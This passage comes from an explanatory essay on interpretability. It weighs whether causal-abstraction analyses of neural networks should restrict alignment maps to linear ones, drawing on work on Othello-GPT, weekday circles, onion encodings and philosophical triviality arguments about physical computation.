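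| Rotation, 8 coordinates per equality | 1.00 |
| Best groups of neurons from a brute-force search | 0.60 |
| Neurons closest to the learned rotation | 0.73 |

The brute-force search tried only groups of adjacent neurons, which may be why it did worse than using the neurons closest to the rotation. Both scores are far below those of the rotations. The scores are the best of three runs and were measured on the same data used to find the maps. Sutter and colleagues later found much the same pattern on new data.

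Two checks make the result more convincing. The first was to run DAS on networks with random weights, where it raised IIA above chance only when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input. The search is therefore not flexible enough to produce a perfect score by itself in a layer of 16 neurons.

The second check used another rotation to look for a part of the first equality's subspace that holds the identity of the first object. The best IIA was 0.51, so the subspace seems to hold the equality itself rather than the objects the network compared.

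The same check gave a different result for BERT, which Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. A rotation of the ninth layer gave perfect IIA for an algorithm with two variables, one for whether the sentences contain a negation and one for whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". But a second rotation split the entailment variable into the identities of the two words, with an IIA of up to 0.98. The linear subspace encoded the two words, from which the model could compute the relation, so perfect linear IIA had identified the wrong variable.

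These experiments are good evidence that a variable can occupy a linear subspace without having its own neurons. They are weaker evidence on whether networks encode variables linearly or non-linearly. In the second and third layers of the equality network, the best IIA for a 16-neuron layer fell to 0.57 and 0.50. The network may have merged the two equalities into its answer by then, or it may have stored them in a form that no rotation can isolate.

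### Whose piece, or which colour?

In the board game Othello, two players place black and white discs on 64 tiles and capture each other's discs. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes Othello-GPT, a small language model trained only to predict legal moves from the moves so far. Non-linear probes could recover the board state from the model's activations, but linear probes did poorly, which suggested that the model stored the board state non-linearly.

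*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) reached the opposite conclusion with the same model by labelling each piece "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move.

| Probe | Accuracy at the earliest point | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty | 62.2% | 75.0% |
| Non-linear, black/white/empty | 63.4% | 98.7% |
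| Linear, mine/yours/empty | 90.9% | 99.6% |

The difference follows from simple algebra. Let m be 1 if a piece belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The piece is black when m × t = 1. If the model stores m and t along two separate directions, black pieces have (m, t) values of (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and white pieces have (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No straight line separates the two colours, although the direction for m gives the owner exactly.

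This also explains why the linear colour probe levelled off at 75%. On average, about 54% of the tiles are filled over a full game. A probe that recognised every empty tile and guessed the colour of every piece would therefore score about 73%.

Whether the encoding is linear therefore depends on the chosen feature. The activations encode "mine" linearly and "black" non-linearly. Tests with interchange interventions would also depend on this choice. Suppose the algorithm stores each tile's colour, and we copy the m-coordinate from source to base. The tile gets the colour that the algorithm predicts if the same player is about to move in both, and the opposite colour otherwise. A researcher would therefore find a perfect linear variable for colour when using only positions with black to move, but not when mixing positions with black and white to move.

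The non-linear map that sends (m, t) to (m × t, t) would fix the mixed case and make the colour algorithm fit as well as the ownership algorithm. A class of maps that includes it therefore can't show which of the two variables the model tracks.

Lee and colleagues warn that we can always protect a claim of linearity from refutation by changing the feature after a linear test fails. In a network with two neurons, we could define the two activations as the features, and every encoding would be linear. For Othello, *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) gives an independent reason for the change, namely that the rules for legal moves depend only on which pieces are yours and which are your opponent's. Its linear probes for ownership reached 90.8% to 99.5%, depending on the layer.

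Nanda and colleagues also tested whether the model uses these directions. They added a probe's direction to the activations at every layer, for example to turn one of the opponent's pieces into the player's own, and compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The intervention reduced the average number of errors per position from 2.72 to 0.10. An earlier method, which edited the activations using a non-linear probe, left 0.12. To erase a piece, they added the direction for "empty", which reduced the errors from 2.73 to 0.02.

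This is strong evidence for linear encoding and causal use in one small model. The linear encoding doesn't explain everything the model does, since in the second half of the game the model often determines the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the probes recover the whole board. The interventions still work in such positions, so Nanda and colleagues suspect that the model has several ways to find legal moves.

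### What theory predicts

A language model's last step gives a mathematical reason to expect linearity. The model turns its final activations emb(x) into probabilities for the next word with a function called softmax:

P(y | x) = exp(emb(x) · unemb(y)) / Σ exp(emb(x) · unemb(y′)),

where unemb(y) is a learned vector for the word y and the sum runs over all words y′. For two words, the sums cancel:

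log [P(queen | x) / P(king | x)] = emb(x) · (unemb(queen) − unemb(king)).

The model's preference between "king" and "queen" is therefore a linear function of its final activations. A general direction for gender would also require the differences for "king" and "queen", "man" and "woman", and other pairs to be parallel. According to Lee and colleagues, Jiang and colleagues argue that training with softmax promotes this kind of structure.

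By construction, these results cover only the last layer. Yet according to Lee and colleagues, researchers most often find the clearest linear encodings in the middle layers and have most often found non-linear ones in the last layer. In one 28-layer model, linear probes and steering for traits such as sycophancy and truthfulness worked best at layer 15. Nobody has explained well why the middle and last layers differ in this way.

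Whether a model encodes a relation linearly also seems to depend on its training data. Lee and colleagues cite Merullo and colleagues, who found that a linear function can map a model's representation of a country to its capital, but not a company to its chief executive. Relations tended to be linear when the pairs often appeared together in the training data.

Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, derive how linear structure develops during training in simplified networks. They consider two binary concepts, such as shape and colour. Let s and c be 1 or −1 for the two shapes and the two colours. Apart from a constant, a layer's average activations for each combination can be written as

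s·u + c·v + s·c·w,

where u, v and w are vectors at right angles to one another. The last term is an interaction between shape and colour. Changing the shape moves the activations by 2(u + w) for red objects and by 2(u − w) for blue ones. The cosine of the angle between these two movements is

α = (1 − ν) / (1 + ν), with ν = |w|² / |u|².

If there is no interaction, α is 1 and the shape has the same direction for both colours. If w is half as long as u, α is 0.6. A linear probe may still recognise the shape perfectly. But a linear swap that copies only the u-coordinate from another object changes the shape and leaves the interaction term s·c·w at its old value, which creates a state that no input produces. Copying the w-coordinate as well brings in the source object's colour.

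For a two-layer linear network, Yang and colleagues found an exact solution for α over the course of training. Its final value is

α = (1 − √(ν_x ν_y)) / (1 + √(ν_x ν_y)),

where ν_x and ν_y are the same ratio for the inputs and for the outputs that the network learns to produce. If the network learns to report shape and colour separately, ν_y is 0 and α ends at 1. Adding layers also increases α.

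This supports linear encoding for variables that the network has to output, but the high-level variables in causal abstraction are usually intermediate steps. In hierarchical equality, the network outputs only whether the two equalities match, which is a pure interaction between them. In that case ν_y grows without limit and α tends to −1, so the layer still encodes the answer while the separate equalities become negligible by comparison. The equality network isn't linear, so the formula doesn't strictly apply, but it suggests one reason why rotations find the equalities in the first layer but not in later ones.

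Yang and colleagues extended the theory to very wide non-linear networks and proved that ReLU and another common non-linear function lower α from its value just before the function is applied. They found the same effect in the vision model DINOv3 and the language model Gemma 4, where removing the non-linear functions made linear probes generalise better. In an image network with many layers, α rose and fell during training and levelled off well below 1. Real networks may therefore encode many concepts in a way that is only approximately linear.

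A less formal argument is that later layers read activations linearly, since each neuron begins with a weighted sum. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) quotes Nanda and colleagues' speculation that models often represent knowledge about the world linearly because matrix multiplication can easily extract different features for different neurons. Geiger, Harding and Icard similarly consider it a decent heuristic, also used in neuroscience, that a system can easily read what is linearly decodable. But a neuron applies a non-linear function straight after the weighted sum, so reading a non-linear encoding can also take little computation. Four neurons were enough in the earlier example of a network that uses a radius. Lee and colleagues call the idea that networks tend to use encodings that take little computation to retrieve largely speculative.

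### Curves inside a linear subspace

In many supposed counterexamples to linear encoding, a variable's values lie on a curve. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in a circle, and the months of the year as well. They also showed that such circles play a causal role when Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B add days or months, for instance to compute which day comes two days after Monday.

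A circle can't be reduced to a single direction, or to two independent ones, because its two coordinates constrain each other. A point's horizontal position leaves at most two possible heights. But a rotation map can isolate the circle's plane, and replacing both coordinates in that plane changes Monday to Thursday exactly. Engels and colleagues call such features multi-dimensional, and in their title they deny only that all features are one-dimensionally linear.

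The point holds for any shape. Suppose the activations have the form

h = f(v) + g(everything else),

where v is the variable, f(v) always lies in one linear subspace, g always lies in another, and the two subspaces meet only at the origin. Copying the coordinates of the first subspace from source to base replaces f(v) for the base with f(v) for the source and changes nothing else. It makes no difference whether the values of f form a line, a circle or a tangle. Seven days have at most seven values of f, and the differences between them fit into six dimensions. A curved encoding is therefore no obstacle to linear alignment maps if the variable has the subspace to itself and the researcher allows enough coordinates.

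The same is true of the helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark found for numbers in GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B, which Lee and colleagues list as a counterexample. In a simplified version with only one circle, the number n has the coordinates

(n, cos(2πn/10), sin(2πn/10)),

so the first coordinate gives its size and the other two give its last digit. The actual encoding combines several circles with different periods. Kantamneni and Tegmark intervened on it and found that the models use it for addition. The helix escapes every single direction, but the simplified version lies in a three-dimensional subspace, where a linear swap can replace 27 with 64.

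Swapping only part of the helix can produce a state that matches no number. If we copy the circle from 64 and leave the first coordinate at 27, the state combines a size of 27 with a last digit of 4. A linear map can isolate the whole number here, but not its digits.

Researchers still disagree about how networks encode the weekdays. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) reexamines the question in Llama 3.1 8B with 6,720 prompts that express different degrees of certainty about two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." If the days are spokes from a common centre, as the title suggests, the encoding is closer to the usual picture of one direction per value. Both a ring and a set of spokes can fit into a linear subspace, so the linear restriction doesn't depend on which shape is correct.

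### Variables that share their directions

A linear map fails when two variables occupy the same directions and do not simply add up. Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024) give the clearest case in a trained network in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*. They trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and update a single state, to memorise and repeat a sequence of symbols. The smallest networks stored each symbol as a direction and its position in the sequence as a magnitude, which the researchers compare to the layers of an onion.

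A simplified version has two symbols, a and b, and sequences of length two. The first symbol adds 1 to its coordinate and the second adds 0.1.

| Sequence | State (amount of a, amount of b) | Second symbol |
|---|---|---|
| aa | (1.1, 0) | a |
| ab | (1, 0.1) | b |
| ba | (0.1, 1) | a |
| bb | (0, 1.1) | b |

All four states lie on one line, and the second symbol alternates along it, so no linear probe can classify that symbol correctly for more than three of the four. A linear swap also fails. If the base is ab, taking the second symbol from either ba or aa should turn it into aa, but a linear swap moves the base in opposite directions for these two sources. It moves the base in the same direction and almost equally far for ba and bb, although bb should leave the base unchanged.

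This encoding has no linear subspace of the kind an alignment map needs, because every subspace that holds the second symbol also holds the first. Csordás and colleagues also showed that the network causally uses the encoding. They trained interventions that learn a scaling factor for each position, and used them to change the symbol stored there.

Networks with 48 or 64 neurons in their state learned only this solution. Those with 128, 512 or 1,024 learned a separate linear subspace for each position, although their encodings were also compatible with an onion-like mechanism. Small networks may have too few dimensions to give every position its own subspace. The implications for large language models are unclear, because they have thousands of neurons per layer but also far more to store.

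In this experiment, training produced networks that use a non-linear encoding, which refutes the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis. The networks were small and trained on only one artificial task, so they are weak evidence about how common such encodings are elsewhere.

### Steering along curved paths

Steering means changing a model's output by moving its activations, usually in a straight line. If the natural activations lie on a curve, the straight line leaves the curve. On a circle of seven evenly spaced days, the midpoint between Monday and Thursday is only 22% of the radius from the centre, far from any day.

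In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages. They averaged the activations for each correct answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They fitted a second curve to the probabilities that the model gave to the possible answers, then measured how well distances between activations correlated with distances along this second curve.

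| Task | Distance along the activation curve | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

When Wurgaft and colleagues moved the activations along the curve, the most probable answer changed from Monday to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Along the straight line, probability jumped between days that are not neighbours, which they call "teleportation". Near the middle of the straight path, unrelated words sometimes became more probable than any single day. They also searched for activations that would produce a natural sequence of answers, and the path they found followed the curve in the activations.

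The interventions show that the shape of the curve affects what the model does between two values, but not that the encoding lies outside every linear subspace. The researchers reduced the activations to 64 dimensions before fitting the curves, so every curve lies in a linear subspace by construction. The two kinds of path also begin and end at the same points, and an interchange intervention that swaps enough coordinates moves the activation directly to the end point, without landing partway.

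Straight-line steering can also disturb a second variable. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) studies a language model whose predictions follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100. Steering in a straight line from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700 made the predictions much more spread out at the point where the mean should have been 500, while following the curved path kept the standard deviation close to 100. The steering vector therefore fails to isolate the mean from the spread, but this doesn't rule out a larger linear subspace that could isolate it.

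*Curveball Steering* (2026) proposes a non-linear steering method and compares it with linear steering on artificial data, two groups of points on a surface of known curvature in 512 dimensions. The non-linear method did better when the curvature was high, and its advantage grew with the curvature. Since the data did not come from a network, the experiment shows how much curvature would matter, but not how much curvature networks have.

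*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* offers indirect evidence from 36 sets of questions about a chat model's behaviour and personality. Steering was more reliable when the training examples gave similar directions and when the steering direction separated examples of the behaviour from counterexamples. The thesis suggests that unreliable steering vectors fail because a straight line approximates the behaviour poorly. The same failures would occur if the behaviour needed several linear dimensions or if its label covered several unrelated behaviours.

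### Is there a known case in a large language model?

In 2025, Geiger, Harding and Icard wrote that there was no known example of a non-linear representation realising a causal variable in a pretrained large language model. They knew of the onion encodings, which occur in small recurrent networks, and of the circular representations of days of the week, which they count as multi-dimensional linear features.

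A counterexample to the 2025 statement would have to show a pretrained large language model using a variable that no linear subspace isolates. The following examples, discussed in more recent papers, don't show this, though they can seem to contradict the earlier statements. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that networks encode relevant features non-linearly. That evidence includes the onion encodings, which were not found in a pretrained large language model. It also includes the grammatical trees that White and colleagues recovered from BERT with a non-linear probe, but a probe can't show that the model uses what it recovers. The number helix encodes a variable that a pretrained large language model does use, but the whole helix lies in a linear subspace. So do the curves that Wurgaft and colleagues found in 2026.

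The table of counterexamples in the survey by Lee and colleagues includes another candidate, from work by Walker and colleagues on GPT2-Large, in which closeness to a central point, rather than a direction, represents the word "an". No linear map isolated this kind of quantity, distance from a point, in the radius network. The GPT2-Large result would count as a counterexample if swapping only that distance changed the model's output in the predicted way.

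Llama 3.1 8B may also encode the carry digit nonlinearly, since linear maps found only a parasite feature for it. But nobody has shown that the model has a carry variable. It could add two-digit numbers another way, for instance with the number helix.

None of these 2026 papers overturns the statement by Geiger, Harding and Icard if "non-linear" means that no linear subspace isolates the variable. If it means only that no single direction isolates it, Engels and colleagues had already found counterexamples in 2024. The lack of a clear case means more if researchers have looked hard for one, but most searches for causal variables in large language models have used linear maps.

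## Whether the choice of linear maps is arbitrary

If neither simplicity nor the evidence about encodings singles out linear maps, researchers may have chosen them arbitrarily. Sutter and colleagues provide the main premises for this charge. The definition of causal abstraction does not mention linearity, and networks compute non-linear functions, so there is no reason in advance to expect linear encodings. Linear maps are also easy to train and invert. A critic can conclude that researchers use only linear maps because they are convenient, but present the restriction as a matter of principle.

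The choice of linear maps matters because other reasonable classes of maps give different results. On the hierarchical equality task, RevNets found the two equalities in a layer where linear maps failed to find them.

Convenience is also a weaker reason to choose linear maps than it used to be, because RevNets are now a practical alternative. They are also easy to invert, and Sutter and colleagues trained them with the same kind of search, though they have more parameters and can be hard to tune.

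The premise about non-linear functions gives the critic weaker support. It shows that a linear encoding isn't guaranteed, but researchers can still have good evidence for expecting one, just as a doctor can have good reason to prescribe a drug that usually works. Whether the choice of linear maps is arbitrary therefore depends on the evidence researchers have for the variables and layers they study.

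### The evidence researchers cite

Lee and colleagues list papers by how they use the linear representation hypothesis. The table counts the papers in each list, and some papers appear in more than one.

| Use of the hypothesis | Papers |
|---|---|
| Theoretical analysis that supports it | 4 |
| Supporting examples | 11 |
| Counterexamples | 6 |
| Analysis of when it holds | 1 |
| Statistical tests | 2 |
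| Critical discussion | 7 |
| Assumption in a theory | 5 |
| Justification for a method | 38 |

The 38 papers in the last row include the 2025 paper by Sutter and colleagues, and only two of the 38 also appear among the supporting examples. These numbers don't show how common each use is in the field, because the survey focuses on papers that refer to the hypothesis by name and lists only a fraction of those.

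Researchers can reasonably rely on other people's evidence if it concerns the same question. But suppose a researcher uses linear maps to look for the subject of a sentence in the middle layers of a new language model, and cites the linear encoding of Othello boards and the theoretical results about softmax. The Othello finding concerns a different feature in a different model, and the softmax results cover only the last layer. Lee and colleagues warn that such citations can create an illusion of theoretical justification.

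They add that if the hypothesis is false for a particular model, layer and feature, the findings of such papers remain valid as observations. But the justification for the method weakens, since an untried non-linear method might have given better results. Where researchers rely on other people's evidence in this way, the critic is right that they have not justified the restriction to linear maps.

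### Physical systems that compute everything

One reply is that a convention can be well or badly chosen even though it is neither true nor false. Philosophers have long debated a similar choice about what conditions a physical system must meet to run a program.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems*, Hilary Putnam gave one of the earliest accounts of when a physical system performs a computation. On his account, it does so if we can map its physical states to the states of the computation so that the two go through matching sequences. If any mapping is allowed, almost any system performs almost any computation. *Does Every Physical System Compute?* gives the example of a piece of the Berlin Wall running Microsoft Word.

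Putnam argued for a version of this conclusion in 1988. Chalmers reconstructs the argument in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996). Suppose we have a rock between 12:00 and 12:07, and a machine that alternates between two states, A and B. The rock is never in the same total physical state twice, because radiation from its surroundings keeps changing it. We can therefore let A stand for the states the rock is in during the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes, and B for those in the other minutes. The rock then goes through the sequence ABABABA, as the machine does. John Searle reached a similar conclusion in 1990 with a less detailed argument.

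Some critics object that these groups of states are unnatural. Chalmers sets this objection aside because he sees no objective distinction between natural and unnatural states that could support it. The same doubt applies to anyone who defends linear maps simply as the natural ones.

His own objection is that a real implementation must also behave correctly in situations that did not occur. Whenever the system is in a state that stands for A, it must move to one that stands for B. Any states the machine never entered during those seven minutes also need physical counterparts. The rock meets neither condition, since a passing cloud could have sent it into a different state. Interchange interventions test networks in a similar way, by putting them into states they would not otherwise have reached.

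Chalmers then shows that this requirement is still too weak. A system that contains a reliable clock and a dial with enough positions meets it for every machine that takes no input. For machines with inputs, the system also needs a memory that records everything it has received. If a device with such a memory and a dial outputs zero for every number it receives, it counts as implementing a program that works out whether each number is prime and then outputs zero either way.

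The triviality theorem for networks works in much the same way. It assumes that different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so the activations at any layer identify the input. Geiger, Harding and Icard call the theorem an even stronger triviality argument than the earlier ones.

To block the trick, Chalmers requires the machine's state to be a list of components, each corresponding to a separate physical region, and requires the regions to influence one another as the components do. Few physical systems meet these requirements for a complex machine. In a network, the closest equivalent is to give each variable its own neurons, but this rule would miss variables that can be found with a rotation, such as the two equalities. Chalmers mentions that there are alternatives to separate regions. Alignment maps provide one by re-describing the state before dividing it up, but the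 triviality returns if every invertible re-description is allowed.

A useful convention therefore has to exclude enough maps to make the test informative and allow enough to find the variables that networks have. Matching variables directly to individual neurons is too restrictive to find them, and allowing every invertible map makes the test uninformative. Linear maps met both requirements when Sutter and colleagues tested them on networks trained to implement a known algorithm. This is a good reason to use them even if the linear representation hypothesis doesn't hold in general.

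The two requirements narrow the choice of maps but don't settle it, since the critic can reply that other classes might meet both equally well. For example, adding polar coordinates to the linear maps would admit the radius network, and nobody has shown that doing so would make the test trivial.

*Computation in Context* (Curtis-Trudel, 2024) argues that claims about computation need not be trivial even if every system computes everything. The context supplies a particular way of regarding a system, and whether the system implements a given model is a substantial question relative to that way of regarding it. Similarly, "the network implements this algorithm through a linear map" can be true or false, even though the claim is almost always true without the restriction to linear maps. But the same holds for any sufficiently narrow class of maps, including one that contains a single randomly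 chosen RevNet, so a restriction isn't a good one just because it makes the claim non-trivial.

The Stanford Encyclopedia also describes a restriction unrelated to linearity. According to Anderson and Piccinini (2024), a physical state that stands for a computational state must carry exactly as much information about the rest of the computation as the computational state does. A rock warming in the sun fails this test. If two of its temperatures both stand for 0, one can also tell from the exact temperature how far the sequence has got. The map in the proof of the triviality theorem would fail too, because it puts a label for the whole input into every coordinate. But many legitimate maps might fail as well, because the activations that stand for a variable in a trained network usually also vary a little with the rest of the input. Researchers would therefore have to choose a tolerance for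 the rule.

### Restricting explanation instead of implementation

Geiger, Harding and Icard keep their permissive definition of implementation and instead restrict what counts as an explanation. They start from an interventionist view, on which explaining an outcome means identifying what would change it. Even a contrived map fully meets this standard. They compare the triviality theorem to proofs, often presented as good news, that any agent that behaves successfully must have a certain internal structure.

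People usually want an explanation to cover more than the behaviour they have recorded, including what the system will do after further training. The task is often open-ended, so no list of test inputs covers it.

Suppose a child solves the hierarchical equality task with a pair of shapes and a pair of faces. One explanation is that the child judges whether each pair matches and then compares the two judgements. If so, the child should also be able to solve the task with a pair of shapes and a pair of arrows, provided they can tell up from down, because they can judge the arrows in the same way as the faces. If the child fails, we conclude that the judgement was not about sameness in general.

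In a network, the new objects would have to produce the right value in the activations that stand for Y2. A contrived map gives little reason to expect this, because it may have matched states to values one input at a time. Geiger, Harding and Icard expect better predictions if the map picks out parts that are "native" to how the system works. They suggest that this can partly justify linear maps, but add that researchers will probably also have to deal with more complex geometries.

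Researchers' purposes already influence which algorithm they prefer. Suppose a network solves the task except that it treats one pair of different objects as equal. An algorithm that includes this mistake fits the network perfectly. We might still prefer the algorithm without it, because it is simpler and may predict more, and say that the network misrepresents that pair. Geiger, Harding and Icard point out that talk of misrepresentation seems to depend on being able to prefer a less accurate description. If researchers can give up some accuracy for usefulness when they choose an algorithm, it is hard to see why they can't when they choose a class of maps.

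This answers the charge of arbitrariness well, because a choice that serves a purpose is not arbitrary. It also allows the right class of maps to differ between systems. Neuroscientists commonly use linear maps to relate brain activity to computational models, and Geiger, Harding and Icard cite critics who find these maps too permissive and others who suggest they are unnecessarily restrictive.

Justifying linear maps by their predictions on new inputs turns part of the convention back into an empirical claim. The choice of prediction as a goal is neither true nor false, but whether linear maps serve that goal better than other maps is a question of fact. Similarly, navigators can decide what they want from a chart, but it is a fact that a course with a constant compass bearing is a straight line on a Mercator chart and not on most others.

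The resulting empirical claim is not quite the linear representation hypothesis. Linear maps might predict well for a variable with a slightly curved encoding, as long as new inputs stay close to the old ones. They might also predict badly in a network that encodes all its features linearly, because a linear map can combine two unrelated directions into a parasite feature, and such a map may fail on other kinds of input.

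The account also needs a definition of "native" that is independent of how well a map predicts. If a native map is defined as one that predicts well, the account is true by definition. We could instead call a map native if it isolates what later layers use. This definition is informative, but applying it requires evidence about those layers. In the radius network, the next layer computes the radius from both neurons, so that evidence would favour polar coordinates over linear maps.

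### Bending a layer and undoing the bend

Another argument that the choice is arbitrary is that we can make an encoding linear or non-linear without changing what the network computes. We can apply an invertible non-linear function to a layer's activations and have the next layer invert it.

Take a layer with two neurons whose state is h = (a, b), where a is −1, 0 or 1 and b is 0 or 1. Now replace it with a layer whose state is

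k = (a, b + |a|).

The next layer can undo this with three neurons, ReLU(k1), ReLU(−k1) and ReLU(k2). The first minus the second is a, and the third minus the other two is b. The rest of the computation can stay the same, so the two networks give the same output on every input.

In the original layer, b is the second neuron, so a linear map can isolate it. In the bent layer, the second neuron holds b + |a| instead, and no linear map isolates b. The states with b = 0 are now (−1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 1), and those with b = 1 are (−1, 2), (0, 1) and (1, 2). No straight line separates the two groups, because (0, 1), where b is 1, lies halfway between (−1, 1) and (1, 1), where b is 0. Swaps fail for the same reason. If the base is (0, 0), a linear swap that correctly leaves it unchanged for the sources (−1, 1) and (1, 1) also leaves it unchanged for (0, 1), although b should then become 1.

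It follows that "b is linearly encoded" is a fact about how a network computes its function, not about the function itself. Causal abstraction is concerned with both, which is why it involves looking inside the network. The two networks differ in ways that matter to someone who studies them. Later neurons can read b with one weighted sum in the original, but need an extra layer of neurons first in the bent version. Further training would probably also change the two networks differently, because gradient descent acts on their weights, which are different.

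Linearity is therefore relative to the coordinates in which the next layer takes its weighted sums. Researchers don't choose these coordinates, because they are part of the network. A critic can still ask why information the network can extract with one weighted sum should count for more than information that takes two layers to extract. One answer is that a single weighted sum takes less computation, but this relies again on the preference for simplicity.

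### Changes that an architecture already permits

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, ask the more general question of when two sets of activations count as the same representation. They argue that researchers should state which changes of coordinates they regard as mere changes of description. Such a set of changes is an equivalence group, and they compare three:

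- **Isometries** are rotations, reflections and shifts, which preserve lengths and angles.
- **Similarities** also include scaling all activations by the same factor, which preserves angles but not lengths.
- **Affine changes** include every invertible linear map, with or without a shift. They preserve straight lines and the dimensions of subspaces, but not angles.

A larger group has fewer properties that stay the same under all its changes, so researchers can make fewer claims. The bend above is not in any of the three groups.

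Researchers aren't entirely free to choose the group, because some changes of coordinates make no difference to the model. Attention, which combines information from different words, provides an example. It compares a list of numbers for one word, called a query q, with a list for another word, called a key k. In the basic version, the comparison affects the output only through the dot product q · k. For any invertible matrix Λ,

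(Λq) · (Λ⁻ᵀk) = q · k,

where Λ⁻ᵀ is the transpose of Λ's inverse. We can build both changes into the model's weights, and it will compute exactly the same function. Yao and colleagues conclude that a claim about what the model computes must remain true after every such change. An analysis may choose a larger group than the architecture permits, but not a smaller one.

KeyDiff saves memory by discarding keys according to the angles between them. Two versions of a model can compute the same function and still lead KeyDiff to discard different keys. The angles are therefore not a property of the function that the model computes, though KeyDiff may still work well in practice.

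The same reasoning applies to alignment maps. Suppose a key has two coordinates, with variable a along (1, 1) and variable b along (1, −1). These directions are perpendicular, so a rotation can isolate each variable. Now suppose we multiply the first coordinate of every key by 3 and divide the first coordinate of every query by 3. The dot products stay the same, but a now lies along (3, 1) and b along (3, −1), at an angle of about 37 degrees. To change a alone, a swap has to move the key along (3, 1) and ignore differences along (3, −1), so it has to read the key along (1, 3), which is perpendicular to (3, −1). Swapping one coordinate after a rotation always reads and moves the key along the same direction, so no such rotation can isolate a any more, although a general linear map still can.

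At this point in the model, whether a rotation succeeds can therefore depend on which equivalent version of the model we happen to test. If we want the verdict to be the same for all equivalent versions, and we allow the unchanged coordinates in one version, then we must allow every invertible linear map across the others. The invertible linear maps are the smallest class that meets this condition, so here, at least, the linear restriction is not arbitrary.

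The argument gives a different result for the many language models that use rotary position embeddings. These embeddings rotate pairs of coordinates in each query and key by an angle that depends on the word's position. Yao and colleagues prove that this generally reduces the permitted changes to one rotation and one scaling factor for each pair. For keys with 64 coordinates, this leaves 64 adjustable parameters instead of 4,096. The permitted changes can still alter angles between vectors, because different pairs can have different scaling factors, but the smallest class of maps is far narrower than the class of linear maps.

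Changing the queries and keys in this way has no effect on the residual stream, so it gives no reason to allow anything beyond the original coordinates there. This limits the argument's usefulness, because researchers most need such a reason in the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues recommend searching for variables.

The architecture sets only the minimum range of transformations that leave a layer equivalent to the original. In these examples, all the changes it permits are linear, so it gives no reason to treat the nonlinearly transformed layer as equivalent, though a researcher still could. The freedom to apply any nonlinear transformation comes from imagining a different network, with extra neurons to undo the transformation.

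Someone who studies a particular trained model may object that training produced one set of weights, and that the angles in that model are real. Yao and colleagues agree, but add that these angles are properties of the weights and the training procedure, so anyone who wants to generalise must show that they are stable across training runs. It is reasonable to hold linear encodings in the residual stream to the same standard. For one task, the evidence from the additional Pythia training runs that Sutter and colleagues analysed largely meets it.

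Linear maps can also be too permissive. Yao and colleagues cite a result by Kornblith and colleagues that an invertible linear map can turn one set of activations into any other if the layers have at least as many neurons as the sample has inputs and the activations for different inputs are linearly independent in each set. A researcher with 1,000 inputs and a layer of 4,096 neurons can therefore fit a great deal with linear maps alone. How much a restriction on maps excludes depends on the amount of data as well as the class of maps allowed.

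### Constraints from linguistics

If the mathematics of networks allows several classes of alignment maps, knowledge of the task might narrow the choice. Salhan and Voudouris propose this for language models in *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They would restrict alignment maps to subspaces consistent with rules that linguists have described, and test each rule by intervening on the model. They also propose a measure of how compactly a model stores a rule.

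One of their examples uses a Turkish sound rule. When an ending that begins with "g" follows "sen", the "n" changes to the sound at the end of "sing", written "ŋ", so "sen" + "ge" becomes "seŋge", while "sen" + "de" stays "sende". If a model has an internal feature for this rule, switching the feature off should produce "senge", and forcing it on should produce "seŋde". Neither form follows the rule, so it is not obvious why a model that only imitated correct forms would produce them.

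These predictions are more specific than a preference for linear maps, and they could turn out to be false. They would also count against algorithms with no linguistic basis, such as one where the subject's gender determines the verb's number.

But linguistic theory mainly constrains the algorithm, by specifying which variables to look for and what should happen when they change. The triviality theorem applies to linguistically sensible algorithms as much as to absurd ones, so a sufficiently flexible map could make an untrained model produce "senge" and "seŋde" whenever the algorithm predicts them. The proposal avoids this only because it is stated in terms of subspaces, which are normally linear, so it adds a constraint but still needs the linear restriction.

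Researchers also risk assuming what the experiment should test. A language model may produce correct Turkish without using the rules linguists have written down. If researchers admit only maps that fit those rules, they can't learn from a failed search what the model does instead.

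## What would vindicate or refute the restriction

What counts as evidence against the restriction to linear maps depends on how a researcher defends it. A convention can't be refuted, but it can turn out to be useless. The table gives conditions for success and failure under each reading.

| Reading | Succeeds if | Fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Convention | Knowing what a network "linearly implements" helps researchers predict or control it | Another class of maps serves the same purpose better |
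| Simplicity prior | Linear maps isolate most of the variables that networks use | Networks often use variables that only a non-linear map isolates |
| Empirical claim | The named model uses the variable, and a linear subspace isolates it at the named layer for the named inputs | The model uses the variable there, but no linear subspace isolates it |

The usefulness of a convention depends on the task. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, suggest that steering a model requires knowing which subspace belongs to a concept, while editing a single piece of knowledge requires knowing the individual coordinates. A map that is good enough for steering may be too imprecise for editing. They also warn that success on one set of inputs supports wider conclusions only if it rules out explanations that fit those inputs equally well but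 fail elsewhere.

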